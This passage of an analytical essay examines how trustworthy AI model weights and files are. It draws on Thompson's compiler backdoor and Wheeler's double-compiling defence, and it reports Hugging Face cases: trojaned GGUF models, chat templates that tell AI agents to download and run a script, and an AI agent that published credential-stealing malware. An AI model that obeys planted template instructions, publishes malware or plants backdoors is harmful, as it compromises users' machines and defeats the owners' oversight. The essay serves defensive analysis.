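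Even if all the premises are true, they establish only that some risk remains, as it does with bridges and medicines, which people use anyway. The argument doesn't establish how large the risk is, which is what an owner needs to know. It still matters in practice for a system in which a single triggered command could do serious harm, because the owner of such a system can't rely on a passed test alone.

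The premise about provenance is the most open to dispute. An owner who could check the product itself wouldn't need records showing that every party can be trusted, and software engineers found a way to check software for a very similar attack.

### Thompson's compiler

A compiler translates human-readable source code into an executable program that people mostly can't read. Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), described how a compiler could plant a backdoor that appears in no source code.

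The attacker adds a rule to the compiler's source. Whenever the compiler translates "login", the program that checks passwords, it inserts code that also accepts one password known to the attacker. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this rule, so the attacker adds a second. The C compiler is itself written in C, and programmers use each version to build the next. The second rule makes the compiler insert both rules into any compiler it translates. The attacker builds the altered compiler once, installs it and deletes both rules from the source. The installed compiler will still insert them into every later version.

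The attacker's password is the trigger, and access to the machine is the payload. All other passwords work as before, so a test shows no difference unless it includes the trigger. Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that the same trick would work in an assembler, a loader or a chip's built-in microcode, where it would be even harder to find.

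The idea was already ten years old. Thompson had read it in an Air Force critique of Multics, an early operating system. Later work traces the idea to a 1974 evaluation by Karger and Schell.

Two accounts, neither first-hand, differ on how well the attack worked in practice. According to *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (Schneier, 2006), Thompson used it on an experimental victim who never noticed, even after examining the executable code, because the compiler had also rigged the program used for the examination. But according to thaliaarchi's personal notes, *Trusting Trust*, a colleague of Thompson's in another department noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, and rebuilt it in a way that happened to remove the backdoor.

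### Compiling twice

For two decades, people widely assumed that this attack had no answer. Wheeler published one in 2005 and extended it in a dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009). The method needs a second compiler that the attacker hasn't subverted in the same way. It also needs two pieces of source code, one for the suspect compiler and one for its "parent", the compiler that supposedly built it. The defender then takes three steps:

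1. Use the second compiler to build the parent from its source.
2. Use this new parent to build the suspect compiler from its source.
3. Compare the result, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler.

The new parent won't be identical to the original parent, because different compilers produce different executables. But both parents implement the same source code, so they should turn the same input into the same output. The result of step 2 will match the suspect compiler exactly if that compiler is clean, but will differ if it contains Thompson's rules, because neither source code contains them and the second compiler is unlikely to add them.

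Wheeler formally proved that the method works under its stated assumptions. He also demonstrated it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one that had been deliberately corrupted.

The second compiler can be slow, and it can even contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect this comparison. An attacker would have to subvert both compilers, and the defender can choose the second one after the attack. *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* also explains that a match shows only that the executable corresponds to its source code, not that the source code is harmless. Somebody still has to read the source, which programmers know how to do.

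### Whether the same check works for models

The data, training program, starting weights and random numbers used to train a model are its closest equivalent to source code. Training is like compiling that code, and the resulting weights are like the executable. An owner with all of these inputs could repeat the training and compare the new weights with the original ones.

In practice, the weights would rarely match bit for bit, because tiny rounding differences between runs grow over many training steps. Developers can make training repeatable by fixing the order of operations and the random numbers, though this usually slows training. Wheeler's method similarly requires the parent compiler to give the same output every time.

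Repeatable training would still lack the diversity that makes Wheeler's method strong. The second compiler can have a completely different design because the parent compiler's exact output depends only on the parent's source code. The exact output of training also depends on how the hardware rounds numbers, so the owner might need the same kind of chip and the same software as the original developer to get a match. These could contain the same tampering.

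A match would also prove less than it does for a compiler, because the owner would still have to check the training data. Hu and colleagues trained each of their small models on 100 billion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need roughly 570 years to read that much text, and might not recognize a poisoned document.

Exact comparison works much better for the later steps in the chain. Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight quantized files once they had the right settings, so an owner doesn't have to trust whoever did the quantizing. The same approach should work for merging models or packaging a model with its template, since anyone with the inputs can repeat these short calculations. For many downloaded models, an owner could therefore check the steps after training and rely on provenance mainly for the training.

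An owner who can't repeat the training could instead run two models from unrelated suppliers and act only when they agree. As with Wheeler's method, an attacker would then have to subvert both, and both backdoors would need the same trigger. The owner has to pay to run two models on every input, whereas Wheeler's comparison is needed only once per version. Two models without backdoors will also disagree fairly often, and two developers who collect the same poisoned web pages could train the same backdoor into their models.

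Wheeler thinks the method could extend to chips, but there are two obstacles. It is hard to test whether two chips are the same, and suppliers of ready-made chip components often forbid designers and manufacturers from learning what the components contain. He mentions an X-ray technique that might one day map a whole chip without damaging it.

### The known cases

Attackers have already tampered with models on public hubs. Düzgün's scan of Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 found five malicious repositories with 2,428 downloads. Two of the models, from the account Mir2k, had a Windows trojan hidden in the file. The other three, from the account timdedid, had a template with instructions for AI agents to download and run a script.

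*Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) independently confirmed part of this. By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. A copy of one malicious file was still available on Ollama, another service for downloading models, and its hash matched the one Düzgün had published. This confirms that the file exists and that Hugging Face disabled the repositories, but not that the scan found everything.

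The number of victims is unknown. Düzgün's headline mentions more than 2,400 victims, but that figure counts downloads, and one person can download a file several times. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) gives 1,946 downloads for the two Mir2k models. Anyone who downloaded them before 26 November received the trojan without the template that prompts the user to run it. Even with the template, nothing happens until the user pastes a command into PowerShell, the Windows command line.

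How common such files are depends on what one compares them with.

| Group of models on Hugging Face | Number | Share found to be malicious |
|---|---|---|
| All public repositories | 3,273,389 | 1 in 655,000 |
| Repositories with GGUF files | 226,310 | 1 in 45,000 |
| Models advertised as having no safeguards (July 2026) | More than 6,500 | At most about 1 in 1,300 |

The number of GGUF repositories comes from Faisal (2026), *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, and the number of models without safeguards comes from Stokel-Walker (2026), *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. The last row is rough because the count is four months older than the scan. It is still the most relevant row for people who want models without safeguards, since all five malicious repositories advertised them. The original developers rarely publish such versions, so these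 users have to rely on strangers.

These attacks were not very stealthy. The altered Mir2k template made the model begin every answer with the command, so a single test question would have exposed it. The timdedid template needed a trigger, but the trigger was "What is", which almost any set of test questions would contain. None of the five relied on edited weights, though the scan didn't check for edited weights.

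A scan on one day also misses whatever the hub has already removed. On 24 November, Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories linked to another campaign, described in ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). An AI agent had published a supposed language model whose files contained a program for stealing credentials. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine and exposed the agent's keys. The security company JFrog investigated the campaign and found no sign of other victims.

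Tampering inside a company has also become public. In May 2025, after its chatbot Grok began bringing up South African racial politics in reply to unrelated questions on X, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt. The company said the change had bypassed its normal review and promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without one. The incident supports the premise that one person with access can alter a system used by millions, but this change needed no trigger, so users noticed it the same day.

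### Why few known cases prove little

The lack of known attacks through edited weights would be reassuring only if people were likely to notice such attacks. Suppose that a scan of N models finds no tampered ones, and that it would have caught each tampered model with probability d. With 95% confidence, the share of tampered models is then below about 3/(N × d). For the 226,310 GGUF repositories, the limit depends heavily on d:

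| Chance of catching each tampered model | Highest plausible share of tampered models |
|---|---|
| 91.4% (the detection rate of the Lazarus detector) | 1 in 69,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 750 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 75 |
| 0% | No limit |

If a scan doesn't examine a model's weights, its failure to find edited weights is not evidence of how common they are, because we would expect the same result whether such edits are common or don't exist.

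The known cases are also a biased sample, because many involved mistakes a careful attacker would avoid. The Mir2k models displayed their command to every user, the agent in the JFrog case infected itself, and Thompson's compiler, if the personal notes are right, kept growing in size. An attacker who edits seven dormant neurons and chooses a rare trigger leaves far less to notice.

Hidden attacks aren't necessarily common. A backdoor has to do something eventually, and each use can prompt an investigation by leaving evidence such as stolen money or a strange command in a log. If criminals were using edited weights on a large scale, somebody would probably have traced at least one theft back to a checkpoint. The lack of any such report is some evidence against widespread use, but it does little to rule out a few backdoors that nobody has triggered yet, or that an attacker has used once against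 a single target.

### Cheaper ways to attack

Most criminals may have no reason to edit a model's weights. *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a campaign in December 2026 that used Hugging Face but involved no model. Its pages advertised video game cheats and led visitors to a program that steals their data. Someone who wants to steal passwords from as many people as possible gains little from a backdoor that lies dormant for months.

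Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to editing a model, since the AI agents in Dabholkar and colleagues' experiments planted backdoors for less than $30 each. It is harder to persuade a victim to use the altered model for something valuable and to make sure that the model encounters the trigger. That effort makes more sense for an attacker with one important target, such as a bank or a government department. Zeng and colleagues therefore warn developers of closed models about insiders, as well as users of public hubs about strangers. Scans of public hubs would not reveal an insider's attack on a closed model.

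Ordinary criminals could also turn to editing weights. Hubs can scan for poisoned templates and hidden programs far more easily than for edited weights. If they start to block these simpler methods routinely, attackers will have more reason to edit weights instead.
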